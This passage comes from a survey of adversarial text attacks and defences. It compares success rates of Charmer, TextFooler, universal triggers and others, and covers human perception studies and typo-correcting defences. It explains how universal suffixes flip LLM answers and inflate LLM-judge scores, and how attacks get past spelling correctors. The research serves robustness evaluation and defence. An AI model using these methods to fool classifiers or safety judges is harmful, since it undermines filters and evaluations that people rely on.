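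Liu and colleagues attacked only questions that Jev had correctly and confidently answered "yes". With one suffix for each of nine datasets, they changed the answer for 114 of 264 new documents, or 43%. A neutral note of the same kind changed no answers. Separate searches for each document succeeded on 32% of their targets. That comparison favours the universal suffixes, because a universal search could test 5,000 versions on ten documents each, or about 50,000 queries, while the search for a single document stopped at 2,000 queries. But the attacker has to run the longer search only once.

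Transfer between tasks varies widely. A suffix found on full-length scientific papers, with a question about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, with questions about topics such as sports and chemistry. The average over all 72 combinations of suffix and dataset was 18%. Each combination used only 20 documents, so the individual percentages are rough.

A classifier isn't necessarily robust because a suffix changes few of its answers, since the search may have missed a much better suffix. This happened on AG News, where the suffix found on that dataset changed only 10% of the answers, but the one from the scientific papers changed at least 90%.

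The cause also seems to differ from the one in SNLI, where a single word such as "nobody" was enough. When Liu and colleagues changed or reordered the words in their suffixes, no altered version worked on more than 4% of the documents overall. The suffixes don't act as commands either. Common injections that told Jev which answer to give changed no correct answers in 10,240 tests. A developer who tested only those injections would have concluded that the model was safe.

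Liu and colleagues also found that universal suffixes can weaken a model's judgement when it serves as a safety check.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model to grade the output of other models. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe such a judge as a function R = P_θ(X, C). The model, with parameters θ, receives the samples X and a context C, which holds the instructions, criteria and any worked examples. It returns an evaluation R, which may be a score, a ranking or a label. A judge that marks each answer "correct" or "incorrect" is a text classifier with its task written into the prompt.

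Judge models are vulnerable to universal phrases because the same model applies the same criteria to thousands of answers, so someone who finds a phrase that raises the grade can attach it to every answer they submit. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which universal texts inflated judges' scores. Validity is usually less of a problem here than in SNLI, since an irrelevant phrase doesn't make a wrong answer correct.

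Research on the subject is still young. Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 publications on the security of such judges and selected 45 for detailed review. They also note that when a judge compares two answers, its choice can depend on which one comes first, even without an attacker. Anyone testing a trigger phrase on such a judge therefore has to present the answers in both orders, or they may mistake an effect of position for an effect of the phrase.

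## How the success rates compare

The swarm search using HowNet succeeded on 91.2% of sentences, DeepWordBug cut one model's accuracy by 68%, and three trigger words reduced another model's accuracy to 29.1%. These figures can't be used to rank the attacks because they measure different things on different models.

### One attack, several percentages

The attack success rate is normally the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 600 of those 800. A paper could report the result in any of these ways:

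| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Success rate that includes texts already misclassified | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Accuracy under attack | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Fall in accuracy | 80% − 20% | 60 points |
| Relative loss of accuracy | 60 / 80 | 75% |

Falls in accuracy are the easiest results to misread because their relative size depends on the starting accuracy. Alajmi and colleagues tested attacks on Arabic sentiment classifiers. One attack lowered mBERT's accuracy from 87% to 48%, and another lowered MARBERT's from 99% to 60%. Both falls are 39 percentage points, but the number of correct answers fell by 45% for mBERT and 39% for MARBERT.

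If the attacker alters only texts that the model originally classified correctly, the success rate is (A₀ − A₁) / A₀, where A₀ is the accuracy before the attack and A₁ the accuracy after it. A universal trigger is added to the front of every text, including those the model already got wrong. Because it may correct some of those by accident, the formula gives only a minimum for its success rate.

Wallace and colleagues report that the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The trigger must therefore have changed the label of at least 66% (57.1 / 86.2) of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. The share could be as high as 82% if the trigger also corrected all of the 13.8% of reviews that the model had misclassified. The same calculation gives between 73% and 88% for "comedy comedy blutarsky" on negative reviews.

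### Other differences between the tests

Even success rates with the same denominator depend on test conditions such as the edit budget. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that, against the same BERT model on SST-2, Charmer succeeded on 64.02% of sentences with one edit and on 100% with up to ten.

Text length also affects the comparison. Zang and colleagues used only inputs of 10 to 100 words, while the average IMDB review has 234, so their success rates of nearly 100% on IMDB come from shorter-than-average reviews. Longer reviews might have been even easier to attack. Zang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a chosen label, which is stricter than accepting any wrong label when there are three labels.

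Limits on queries reduce the success rates of some search methods far more than others. The genetic algorithm with substitutes from word vectors fooled BERT on 66.2% of SST-2 sentences in Zang and colleagues' tests, which set no limit on queries. With a limit of 500, the same attack reached 36% in a later comparison in *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020).

### Counting only the valid successes

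A success rate also includes texts whose true label has changed. Where people have checked a sample of the successful texts, multiplying the success rate by the share they found valid estimates the rate of valid successes. The last column below shows this estimate, based on the figures Zang and colleagues report for SST-2.

| Attack | Victim | Success | Valid | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
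| HowNet, swarm | BERT | 91.2% | 72.0% | 66% |
| WordNet, greedy | BERT | 64.6% | 66.5% | 43% |
| Word vectors, genetic | BERT | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49% |
| Word vectors, genetic, looser limits | BERT | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47% |
| HowNet, swarm | BiLSTM | 93.8% | 70.5% | 66% |
| WordNet, greedy | BiLSTM | 73.3% | 72.0% | 53% |
| Word vectors, genetic | BiLSTM | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44% |
| Word vectors, genetic, looser limits | BiLSTM | 90.3% | 59.5% | 54% |

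The swarm search keeps its lead when only valid successes are counted, but it loses about a quarter of its apparent successes. In the attack with looser limits, accepting worse substitutes raised the success rate against BERT by 17 points, but the estimated share of valid successes fell slightly, from 49% to 47%. All of the apparent improvement came from texts that people no longer labelled as expected. Against the BiLSTM, the looser limits did produce more valid successes, but the gain was smaller than the rise in the unadjusted success rate.

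These estimates are rough. With 200 judged sentences per attack, sampling error alone is about 6 points either way, which gives a range of 60% to 71% for the swarm's valid successes against BERT and 39% to 47% for those of WordNet with greedy search. People also gave the expected label to only 90.0% of the unaltered sentences, so careless workers or ambiguous reviews account for some of the apparent invalidity. Dividing by 0.9 to allow for this raises the two estimates to 73% and 48%.

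The correction would lower the success rates of character edits much less. In the reader tests for HotFlip and TextBugger, people labelled altered texts almost as accurately as the originals. However, those tests used news items and film reviews of other lengths, so their percentages do not belong in the table.

### Constraints set by human judgement

An attacker can also enforce validity during the search by rejecting doubtful replacements. Morris and colleagues measured how often attacks still succeed with this restriction. They first asked people to rate whether the changes made by two attacks preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic-algorithm attack 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers considered acceptable. One TextFooler example turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling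 and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

They then looked for similarity thresholds at which people generally agreed that the meaning was intact. They raised the minimum similarity between the vectors of the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, and between the original and altered texts to 0.98. A grammar checker rejected any replacement that introduced an error. The search method and the attacked model, BERT, stayed the same.

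| Dataset | TextFooler's own rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs from more varied sources) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Average ratings for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. Most of the fall in success came from the rule about word vectors. When Morris and colleagues removed only that rule, success on Yelp rose to 74.6%. It was 22.9% without the sentence rule and 5.8% without the grammar checker.

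The search method affected the success rate much less than the rules did. On MR, replacing greedy search with the genetic algorithm raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0% under the original rules and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the stricter ones. Switching to the stricter rules lowered the greedy attack's success rate by about 80 points. The genetic algorithm also needed 3,226 queries per text under the original rules, compared with 77 for greedy search, and 4,432 compared with 27 under the stricter ones.

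TextFooler's success rate on MR is 86.6% in one of the paper's comparisons and 91.1% in another, and the paper does not explain the difference. Since the same attack's rate can differ by 4.5 points within one paper, a lead of two or three points between papers is little evidence that one attack is better.

The results of 5% to 15% are far below the 66% estimated for the HowNet swarm, partly because the researchers asked people different questions. Zang and colleagues asked for the sentiment of a sentence, which can survive a swap such as "ham" for "pie". Morris and colleagues asked whether the meaning was preserved, a test that swap would fail. A strict threshold also rejects many harmless replacements, so the low figures understate how many valid adversarial examples exist. They measure how often this particular search can find one when every replacement has to be a close synonym.

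### Fifteen attacks on one model

Zeng and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, built a software library that covers all four ideas and ran its 15 attacks against a BERT model on the same 1,000 SST-2 sentences, all of which the model had classified correctly. Each attack kept its default settings and could make at most 500 queries per sentence. The table shows 11 of the attacks. The similarity scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder and have a maximum of 1.

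| Attack | Kind of change | Success | Queries | Seconds | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 46% | 22 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| VIPER | Similar-looking characters | 27% | 3 | 4.01 | 0.22 |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 25% | 150 | 8.49 | 0.61 |
| HotFlip, word version | Words | 47% | 105 | 2.77 | 0.93 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 78% | 125 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| Swarm | HowNet words | 82% | 178 | 102.44 | 0.89 |
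| Genetic algorithm | Neighbours in word vectors | 36% | 242 | 54.11 | 0.88 |
| TextFooler | Neighbours in word vectors | 90% | 131 | 5.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | Words suggested by BERT | 87% | 52 | 2.38 | 0.86 |
| SCPN | Paraphrase of the sentence | 68% | 11 | 3.58 | 0.56 |
| Universal trigger | Added words | 43% | 2 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Zeng and colleagues say that the attacks were too diverse to share many constraints, so the only one they have in common is the query limit. The figures compare complete programs with all their default rules, so they can't show which kind of change is strongest. TextFooler, for example, reached its 90% under the same lenient standard for synonyms that Morris and colleagues criticized.

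An attack's rules can greatly affect its success rate. In the original paper, strict rules about similar words limited HotFlip's word version to 2% of the SST-2 sentences. It reached 47% here, although the victim model was also different.

The trigger attack's two queries do not include the search done beforehand to find the trigger. After that search, the attack takes less than a tenth of a second per sentence and still works on 43% of sentences. This success rate is well below the minimum of 66% calculated above for the BiLSTM, which may mean BERT relies less on single words.

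The swarm's query count may be unreliable. The swarm took 102 seconds for 178 queries, about 13 times as long per query as TextFooler. The program may spend most of that time on work outside the model, or it may count several texts submitted together as one query. Either way, 178 is hard to reconcile with the thousands of queries that Yoo and colleagues counted for the swarm on similar reviews.

The similarity column has a weakness too, because it gives low scores to some changes that people read easily. VIPER scores only 0.22, although people who tried to restore its texts got at least 93% of the characters right. The sentence encoder that produces the scores is itself a neural network, so accented letters disrupt it much as they disrupt the victim model. The encoder can also give a high score to a text in which a word has been replaced by its antonym, if the result is fluent.

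### Charmer's benchmark

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer and older attacks on publicly available versions of BERT and on Llama 2. Each cell below gives the success rate, mean edit distance and mean time per text on one graphics processor.

| Attack | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, AG News | Llama 2, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81.39%, 3.74, 0.22 s | 60.51%, 11.75, 0.81 s | 50.82%, 5.24, 1.01 s |
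| TextBugger | 68.49%, 5.97, 1.75 s | 50.85%, 19.79, 1.53 s | 41.89%, 8.99, 1.63 s |
| TextFooler | 95.16%, 17.17, 0.90 s | 78.98%, 53.18, 3.75 s | 85.79%, 20.91, 3.54 s |
| Charmer, fast version | 100%, 1.74, 0.34 s | 95.86%, 4.85, 3.12 s | 95.47%, 2.55, 1.47 s |
| Charmer | 100%, 1.47, 1.27 s | 98.51%, 3.68, 8.74 s | not tested |

Charmer has the highest success rate and the fewest edits in every column where it appears. It is slower than DeepWordBug, taking nearly eleven times as long on AG News. Charmer's fast version eliminates much of that extra time, but its success rate is a few points lower.

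Switching the target from BERT to Llama 2 weakened some attacks much more than others. On SST-2, the success rates of DeepWordBug and TextBugger fell by 27 to 31 points, while that of Charmer's fast version fell by fewer than five. The larger model apparently withstands many of DeepWordBug's random typos but is much less robust when the attacker tests which character does the most damage. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, Charmer's fast version fooled Llama 2 on 93.51% of the inputs and TextFooler, the next best, on 64.04%.

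#### Why the rates differ from those of OpenAttack

DeepWordBug fooled BERT on 81% of SST-2 sentences in this benchmark and on 46% in the one by Zeng and colleagues. TextBugger's success rates in the same two benchmarks were 68% and 25%. The query limit can't explain the difference for DeepWordBug, which used an average of 22 of the 500 queries it was allowed.

Differences between the two groups' programs are a more likely cause of the gap than their separately trained BERT models. TextBugger requires a similarity of at least 0.8. Its altered texts averaged 0.91 in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests but only 0.61 in Zeng and colleagues' tests, so the second group's program probably does not apply that minimum in the same way. A paper that cites a success rate for TextBugger without naming the implementation omits a detail that may change the rate by 40 points.

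#### What the edit distance leaves out

Edit distance inherently favours character attacks. Misspelling "delight" as "delihgt" takes two edits, while replacing it with "pleasure" takes seven, even though a reader may prefer the second. TextFooler's average of 17.17 edits therefore doesn't mean its texts look ten times as altered as Charmer's.

The average number of edits also depends on which texts an attack flips. On QNLI against BERT, an older attack that always makes the single most damaging typo averaged 1.57 edits, fewer than Charmer's 1.94. But it succeeded on only 17.70% of the inputs, compared with 97.68% for Charmer, and its average was low because it failed on the inputs that required more edits.

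*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition on attacking classifiers, describes a measure that avoids this problem. The BODEGA score rewards both a changed label and similarity to the original text, and the organizers average it over all attacked texts. Failed attacks lower the average, so an attack gets no advantage from succeeding only on easy inputs. However, the score doesn't show which of the two goals an attack missed, and it relies on an automatic measure of similarity.

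#### Five rules about typos

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested how much the success rate depends on the rules for which typos are allowed. Earlier work on defences had assumed that an attacker would follow five rules: never edit the same word twice, keep the first letter, keep the last letter, skip words of fewer than four characters, and use only lowercase English letters.

Against an unprotected BERT model, the rules lowered Charmer's success rate on SST-2 only from 100% to 96.65%. They made a much larger difference against a defence that groups words with similar spellings and shows the model only the group. The next table gives Charmer's success rate against that defence when the attacker may break only one of the five rules.

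| Rule that the attacker may break | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96% |
| Minimum word length | 0.96% |
| One edit per word | 5.46% |
| Last letter unchanged | 71.72% |
| First letter unchanged | 88.93% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 98.09% |

Letting an attacker type digits or capital letters makes a model that looked almost perfectly robust look almost defenceless, and spammers have no reason to avoid those characters. The defence works well against the typos it was built for, but the 0.96% success rate applies to those typos and is a poor guide to character attacks in general.

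Robustness to one kind of change also does not carry over to another. After adversarial training with single-edit Charmer examples, the success rate of such attacks on BERT fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, but TextFooler's stayed at 95%. Training with examples from a word-replacement attack reduced TextFooler's rate to 71.36%, but single-edit Charmer attacks still succeeded 67.34% of the time. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 92.43% to 80.94%, while training with Charmer examples lowered it only to 87.20%.

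### An Arabic evaluation from 2026

These comparisons all use English text. In July 2026, Alajmi and colleagues reported six attacks on five BERT-type classifiers of Arabic tweets. Two were the inserted diacritics and dialect spellings described earlier. Three others replaced letters with similar-looking ones, important words with suggestions from AraBERT, and conjunctions with others of similar meaning. The last used a language model to paraphrase whole tweets. The table shows accuracy after these last four attacks.

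| Model | Before | Similar letters | Suggested words | Conjunctions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 0% | 81% | 36% | 14% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 17% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 22% |
| mBERT | 87% | 48% | 47.8% | 83% | 28% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 73% | 50% | 55% | 11% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 86% | 60% | 97.5% | 14% |

The attacks rank differently in effectiveness from model to model. Replacing letters with similar ones reduced AraBERT's accuracy to zero but was among the weaker attacks on MARBERT. New conjunctions lowered AraBERT's accuracy by 58 points and mBERT's by four. Character edits would look far more dangerous than word replacements in an evaluation on AraBERT alone, but less dangerous in one on MARBERT alone.

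Paraphrasing caused the largest average fall in accuracy, 76 points, but its validity is doubtful. The paraphrases changed 83% of the text on average, and Alajmi and colleagues checked the meaning only with automatic measures. Unlike the other attacks, this one used the same altered tweets for all five models. Accuracy on a task with two labels fell to between 11% and 28%, far below guessing, so the models mostly agreed with one another and disagreed with the original label. The models may share a weakness, or the paraphrasing program, which was built to summarize, may often have dropped or reversed the sentiment, in which case the models were right. Human readers would have to check the paraphrases to determine which explanation is correct.

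Adversarial training raised accuracy on the paraphrases to between 48% and 67%. It helped less where character edits had lowered accuracy the most, and AraBERT reached only 21% on tweets whose letters had been replaced with similar ones. If many of the paraphrases reversed the sentiment, part of the improvement on paraphrases would be harmful, because the models would have learned to give those texts the wrong label.

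For English, the closest thing to a recent common test is *DecisionRobust*, where Charmer came first, as it did in the 2024 benchmark.

### The methods side by side

The last two columns of the final table give success rates for BERT on SST-2, the only combination of model and dataset on which most of the methods have results. Rates are reasonably comparable only within a column. A dash means the benchmark did not include the method, and neither column has a rate for the imperceptible changes of Boucher and colleagues. Query counts come from Zeng and colleagues where available.

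The most practical method depends on how many texts the attacker has. Someone with one important message to alter can make the many queries that Charmer or swarm search needs. A spammer with a million messages may do better with a trigger that works on 43% of them and needs no further queries than with an attack that nearly always works but needs hundreds of queries per message.

| Method | Kind of change | Search method | Access | Cost for each new text | Zeng and colleagues | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
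|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Characters or words | Gradient estimates with beam search | White-box | About 105 queries, plus gradients | 47% (words) | – |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | Word ranking, then random letters | Probabilities | 22 queries | 46% | 81% |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | Greedy with word ranking | Gradients or probabilities | 150 queries | 25% | 68% |
| Charmer | Characters | Greedy with position ranking | Probabilities | Hundreds of queries per edit | – | 100% |
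| VIPER | Similar-looking characters | None | None | No queries needed | 27% | – |
| Imperceptible changes | Invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings, deletions | Differential evolution | Probabilities or labels | About 350 queries | – | – |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | Greedy in a fixed order | Probabilities | 125 queries | 78% | – |
| HowNet swarm | HowNet words | Particle swarm | Probabilities | 178 queries under a limit, often thousands without one | 82% | – |
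| TextFooler | Neighbours in word vectors | Greedy with word ranking | Probabilities | 131 queries | 90% | 95% |
| Universal trigger | Added phrase | Gradient search in advance | White-box for the search, none afterwards | No queries needed | 43% | – |

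## Whether people and filters notice

A success rate doesn't show whether anyone would notice the attack. Researchers often call an altered text "hard to detect", but the phrase covers three questions, and the same text can give a different answer to each:

- Does the text keep its true label?
- Does a reader find it odd?
- Can a program flag it?

The typo in "the film is a quiet delihgt" leaves the label "positive", but readers and spelling checkers notice it. Replacing the "e" in "delight" with a Cyrillic "e" also preserves the label, and readers see nothing unusual, but a few lines of code can detect the letter. Changing "funny as hell" to "laughable as hell" leaves correct English made of common words, so readers and filters are unlikely to flag it, but the review may have become negative.

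How much it matters that people notice the changes depends on the attacker's purpose. A phishing email has to get past the filter and then convince its reader, so odd wording reduces the number of victims. Someone who advertises illegal goods to willing buyers only needs them to understand the message.

### How readers judge replaced words

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* examined the first two questions for nine word-replacement attacks, including PWWS and the HowNet swarm. The attacks targeted DistilBERT classifiers of film and business reviews, and no text was longer than 50 words. The study had 378 participants. Among the earlier papers whose participant numbers it lists, only TextBugger had more than 20.

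Each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, in random order. For each text, they labelled the sentiment, rated the clarity of its meaning from 1 to 4, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Participants then saw four more altered texts, learned how many words the attack had replaced in each, and tried to identify the replaced words. Finally, they compared these four texts with the originals.

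The table shows results for six of the attacks. The "faster genetic" attack is a quicker version of the genetic algorithm with word vectors, and BAE replaces words with BERT's suggestions.

| Attack | Expected label | Suspected of alteration | Replaced words found | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 2.34 |
| PWWS (WordNet) | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.26 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.72 |
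| Faster genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 3.06 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.40 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 2.64 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | 3.44 |

Both attacks that use a knowledge base did badly. The HowNet swarm produced the most suspicious texts of all nine attacks. Participants left only 31.5% of them unsuspected, so at most 31.5% can have been both valid and natural. More than a third of the swarm's texts also no longer got the expected label.

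BAE shows why suspicion and label preservation need to be measured separately. Its texts were among the least suspicious, but participants gave them the expected label only slightly more than half the time. The words BERT suggests fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning. TextFooler's texts kept their label almost as often as unaltered reviews, but most readers found them suspicious.

Attacks also preserve a text's label more easily than its meaning, since a reader can often tell that a garbled review is favourable but not what the reviewer liked. Participants who compared TextFooler's texts with the originals rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4.

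Participants were more likely to suspect altered texts whose meaning was unclear. They suspected 86.8% of those they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Replacing more words also made a text more suspicious, but had no measurable effect on whether it kept its label. A text can sound strange after ten harmless substitutions and still keep its label, but one badly chosen word can change that label.

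The study probably exaggerates how often readers would notice an attack. It used texts with few and many replacements equally often, whereas a real attack stops as soon as the label changes. Participants also knew that a program had altered some of the texts, and people who are looking for tampering find more of it. Participants suspected about one in five unaltered texts. Native speakers had no advantage. Those with professional proficiency in English were best at spotting altered texts, with 64.6% correct, against 54.8% and 57.0% for the other two groups.

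The researchers may have counted the answers about grammar the wrong way round. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. This error would explain three odd results. First, the attacks whose texts reportedly contained the most errors when participants read them alone added the fewest errors in the comparison with the originals (the correlation across the nine attacks is −0.91). Second, texts with reported errors raised less suspicion than texts without them (44.6% against 73.0%). Third, participants reported fewer errors as the number of replacements grew, while an automatic grammar checker found more. The researchers conclude that grammar is a poor explanation for suspicion, but if they did reverse the answers, grammar errors make a text more suspicious, as one would expect.

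### How readers judge the other changes

Misspellings rarely change the label a reader would give a text. Besides the reader tests for HotFlip and TextBugger, *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) reports a small one. Readers found the sentiment intact in 48 of 50 reviews whose typos had fooled a classifier, and in 49 of 50 unchanged reviews.

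Typos are easy to see, but they don't prove an attack, because ordinary writers make them too. In TextBugger's reader test, people marked a smaller share of the deliberate changes than of the errors that were already in the text. An attacker can therefore pass off one or two typos as ordinary mistakes, but not thirty.

Look-alike and invisible characters leave nothing to see if the font draws them as intended. Accents like VIPER's are legible but easy to see.

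Trigger phrases are conspicuous because they are unrelated to the text that follows. Even the triggers that Song and colleagues designed to read naturally were judged "unnatural" about half the time. Whether triggers change a text's true label is less certain, because the main studies of triggers did not ask readers to label the altered texts.

### Correcting the spelling

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* left out character attacks on the grounds that people spot them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. Alajmi and colleagues also say that a spelling checker can detect these attacks easily. If so, installing a spelling checker is enough to defend against them.

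Pruthi and colleagues built a corrector for this purpose. It sits in front of the classifier and tries to recognise every word before the classifier sees it:

1. It describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Delight" and "delihgt" have the same description.
2. A BiLSTM reads the descriptions of the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position, choosing from the 10,000 most useful words for film reviews.
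3. If it predicts "unknown", the corrector falls back on one of three options. It can pass the word on as typed, replace it with the neutral word "a", or ask a second model trained on a larger collection with about 78,000 words.

The corrector can be judged by how much accuracy it restores under attack and how much it lowers accuracy on unaltered text. These measures take the place of a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, which the corrector doesn't have in the usual sense because it doesn't raise an alarm. The next table gives both for BERT on film reviews. The attacker could swap, drop, add or replace letters inside words of at least four letters, and tried every possible typo until the label changed. For two typos, the attacker kept the most damaging first typo and tried every possible typo as the second.

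| Defence | No attack | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, a free spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Corrector, unknown words as typed | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Corrector with second model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Corrector with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version with the neutral word had an accuracy of 88.3% with no swapped letters, one swap or two, because the description ignores the order of the inner letters. Added and replaced letters lowered accuracy.

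The most accurate corrector, which used the second model, got 6.9 words in 100 wrong, compared with 10.6 for the one that used the neutral word, but it protected BERT slightly less well. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling a word, divided by the number of misspellings tried. For a model like BERT, 100 misspellings led to about 11 different outputs with the neutral word, 15 with the second model and 30 when the corrector left unknown words as typed. An attacker needs only one harmful output, so a corrector that always makes the same mistake can be safer than one that makes fewer but more varied mistakes.

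Two points of accuracy is a small loss for this protection, but the loss varies by task. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, using the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%. The corrector had replaced correctly spelled names with "a", and names often determine whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### Grouping words that share a typo

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gave the attacker far more freedom by allowing one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. "The movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 possible versions, and the average SST-2 sentence has about 10⁹⁷. No search can cover that many, so an ordinary test would only show that one attacker had failed.

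Their defence sorts the 100,000 most common English words into groups and replaces each word with the most frequent member of its group, rather than trying to guess the intended word. For example, a single typo can turn either "at" or "aunt" into "aut". If the two words are in one group, the classifier receives the same input whichever the writer meant. A typo that could come from words in several groups is assigned to the group containing the most frequent of those words. The defence replaces a string that is not a typo of any listed word with BERT's marker for a hidden word.

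The difficulty is choosing the groups. If all words that share a typo have to be together, chains of such links also join words like "at" and "about", which have no typo in common. If every word has its own group, typos can again change the input. Jones and colleagues balance the two with the score

Φ = γ × Fid + (1 − γ) × Stab

Stab (stability) is −Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|, where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and |B(w)| is the number of groups its typos can fall into. Fid (fidelity) is −Σ ρ(w) × ‖v_w − μ_w‖², where v_w is the word's one-hot vector and μ_w is the average vector of its group, weighted by frequency. The constant γ sets the balance between the two, and γ = 0.3 worked best on SST-2.

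The fidelity score penalises merging a rare word with a common one only slightly, because the classifier mostly receives the common one anyway. Suppose a group has two words that make up 90% and 10% of the text. The average vector is (0.9, 0.1), so the squared distance is 0.02 for the common word and 1.62 for the rare one. Weighted by frequency, the loss is 0.018 + 0.162 = 0.18. If both words were equally common, the loss would be 0.50. The program starts with every word in its own group, repeatedly makes the merger that raises Φ most, and stops when no merger raises it further.

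The grouping leaves so few possible inputs that a program can test them all. For 66% of SST-2 sentences, every allowed combination of typos produced the same input. The last column below therefore shows the true worst-case accuracy for the grouped version. For the other two versions, it shows accuracy under a beam search attack, which a better attack might lower further.

| System | SST-2, no attack | SST-2, attacked | Six tasks, no attack | Six tasks, attacked |
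|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 8.7% | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with the corrector | 89.6% | 53.2% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with grouped words | 83.1% | 80.7% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

Grouping lowers accuracy on ordinary text by about 10 points, which is a lot for a service that is seldom attacked. But the attack then lowers accuracy by only about 5 more points. A developer can build the groups once and use them for all six tasks, but must train each classifier on the grouped text.

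### Charmer's answer to the correctors

Results like these led many researchers to consider character attacks solved. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that both defences rely on the five restrictions on typos described earlier, which a real attacker has no reason to follow.

Dropping the rule that allows only lowercase English letters was enough to raise Charmer's success rate against grouped words from 0.96% to 98.09%, and with no restrictions it reached 100%. The corrector was weaker under all five restrictions, with Charmer succeeding 70.34% of the time. That rate rose to 99.22% without the lowercase rule, to 98.58% when the attacker could change first letters, and to 93.91% when it could change last letters. Allowing edits to short words, or a second edit in the same word, added only about 4 points.

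The design of the defences explains the pattern. The corrector relies on the first and last letters to identify a word, so an edit there does the most harm. The grouping only covers typos that obey the rules. Putting a digit inside "delight" produces a string that matches none of them, so the word is replaced with a hidden-word marker. An attacker can therefore hide any word from the classifier with one keystroke. The unrestricted Charmer attack needed fewer edits per sentence against the corrector (1.28 on average) than against BERT without any defence (1.47).

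The guarantee by Jones and colleagues still holds for every typo it covers. A defender could extend the list of typos, but the groups of words that share typos would have to grow. If first letters may change, "cat", "bat" and "hat" must go in the same group, and the classifier would lose more of the meaning.

The defenders' restrictions on character edits have some basis in research on reading, which found that people can read words with jumbled inner letters if the outer letters stay in place. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ignored that limit in their unrestricted attack and used a sentence encoder to check whether the meaning was preserved. The texts that got past the corrector had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, but that score can stay high even when an edit makes the word that conveys the verdict unreadable.

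Even so, the corrector's measured strength depended on who tested it. The next table lists three groups' results on SST-2 film reviews.

| Attack on BERT with the corrector | Tested by | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| One typo | Pruthi and colleagues | 75.0% |
| Two typos | Pruthi and colleagues | 68.0% |
| Up to one typo in every word | Jones and colleagues | 53.2% |
| Charmer with the five restrictions | Abad Rocamora and colleagues | about 26% |
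| Charmer without restrictions | Abad Rocamora and colleagues | 0% |

The last two figures follow from Charmer's success rates and an accuracy of 88.53% before the attack. Each group trained its own copy of the corrector and allowed slightly different typos, which could explain small differences between the figures, but the decline from 75% to zero is far too large to explain this way.

A test of a defence can go wrong by restricting the attacker to the changes the defence was built for, or by adding the defence only after the altered texts have been built. TextBugger's test with a spelling checker had the second flaw, because the attacker had chosen the typos without knowing about the checker. An attacker who ran every candidate through the checker would discard the typos it repairs and keep looking. A defence therefore needs a test in which the attacker searches against the whole system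 and is limited by what a reader will tolerate.

### Checking for rare words

Spelling tools have nothing to correct when the attacker replaces one real word with another. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) starts from the observation that substitutes tend to be rarer than the words they replace. The detector works as follows:

1. Mark every word whose frequency in the training data is below a threshold δ.
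2. Look up words of similar meaning for each marked word, and take the most frequent one.
3. Replace the marked word if the new one is more common.
4. Classify the text again. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer has dropped sharply, flag the text.

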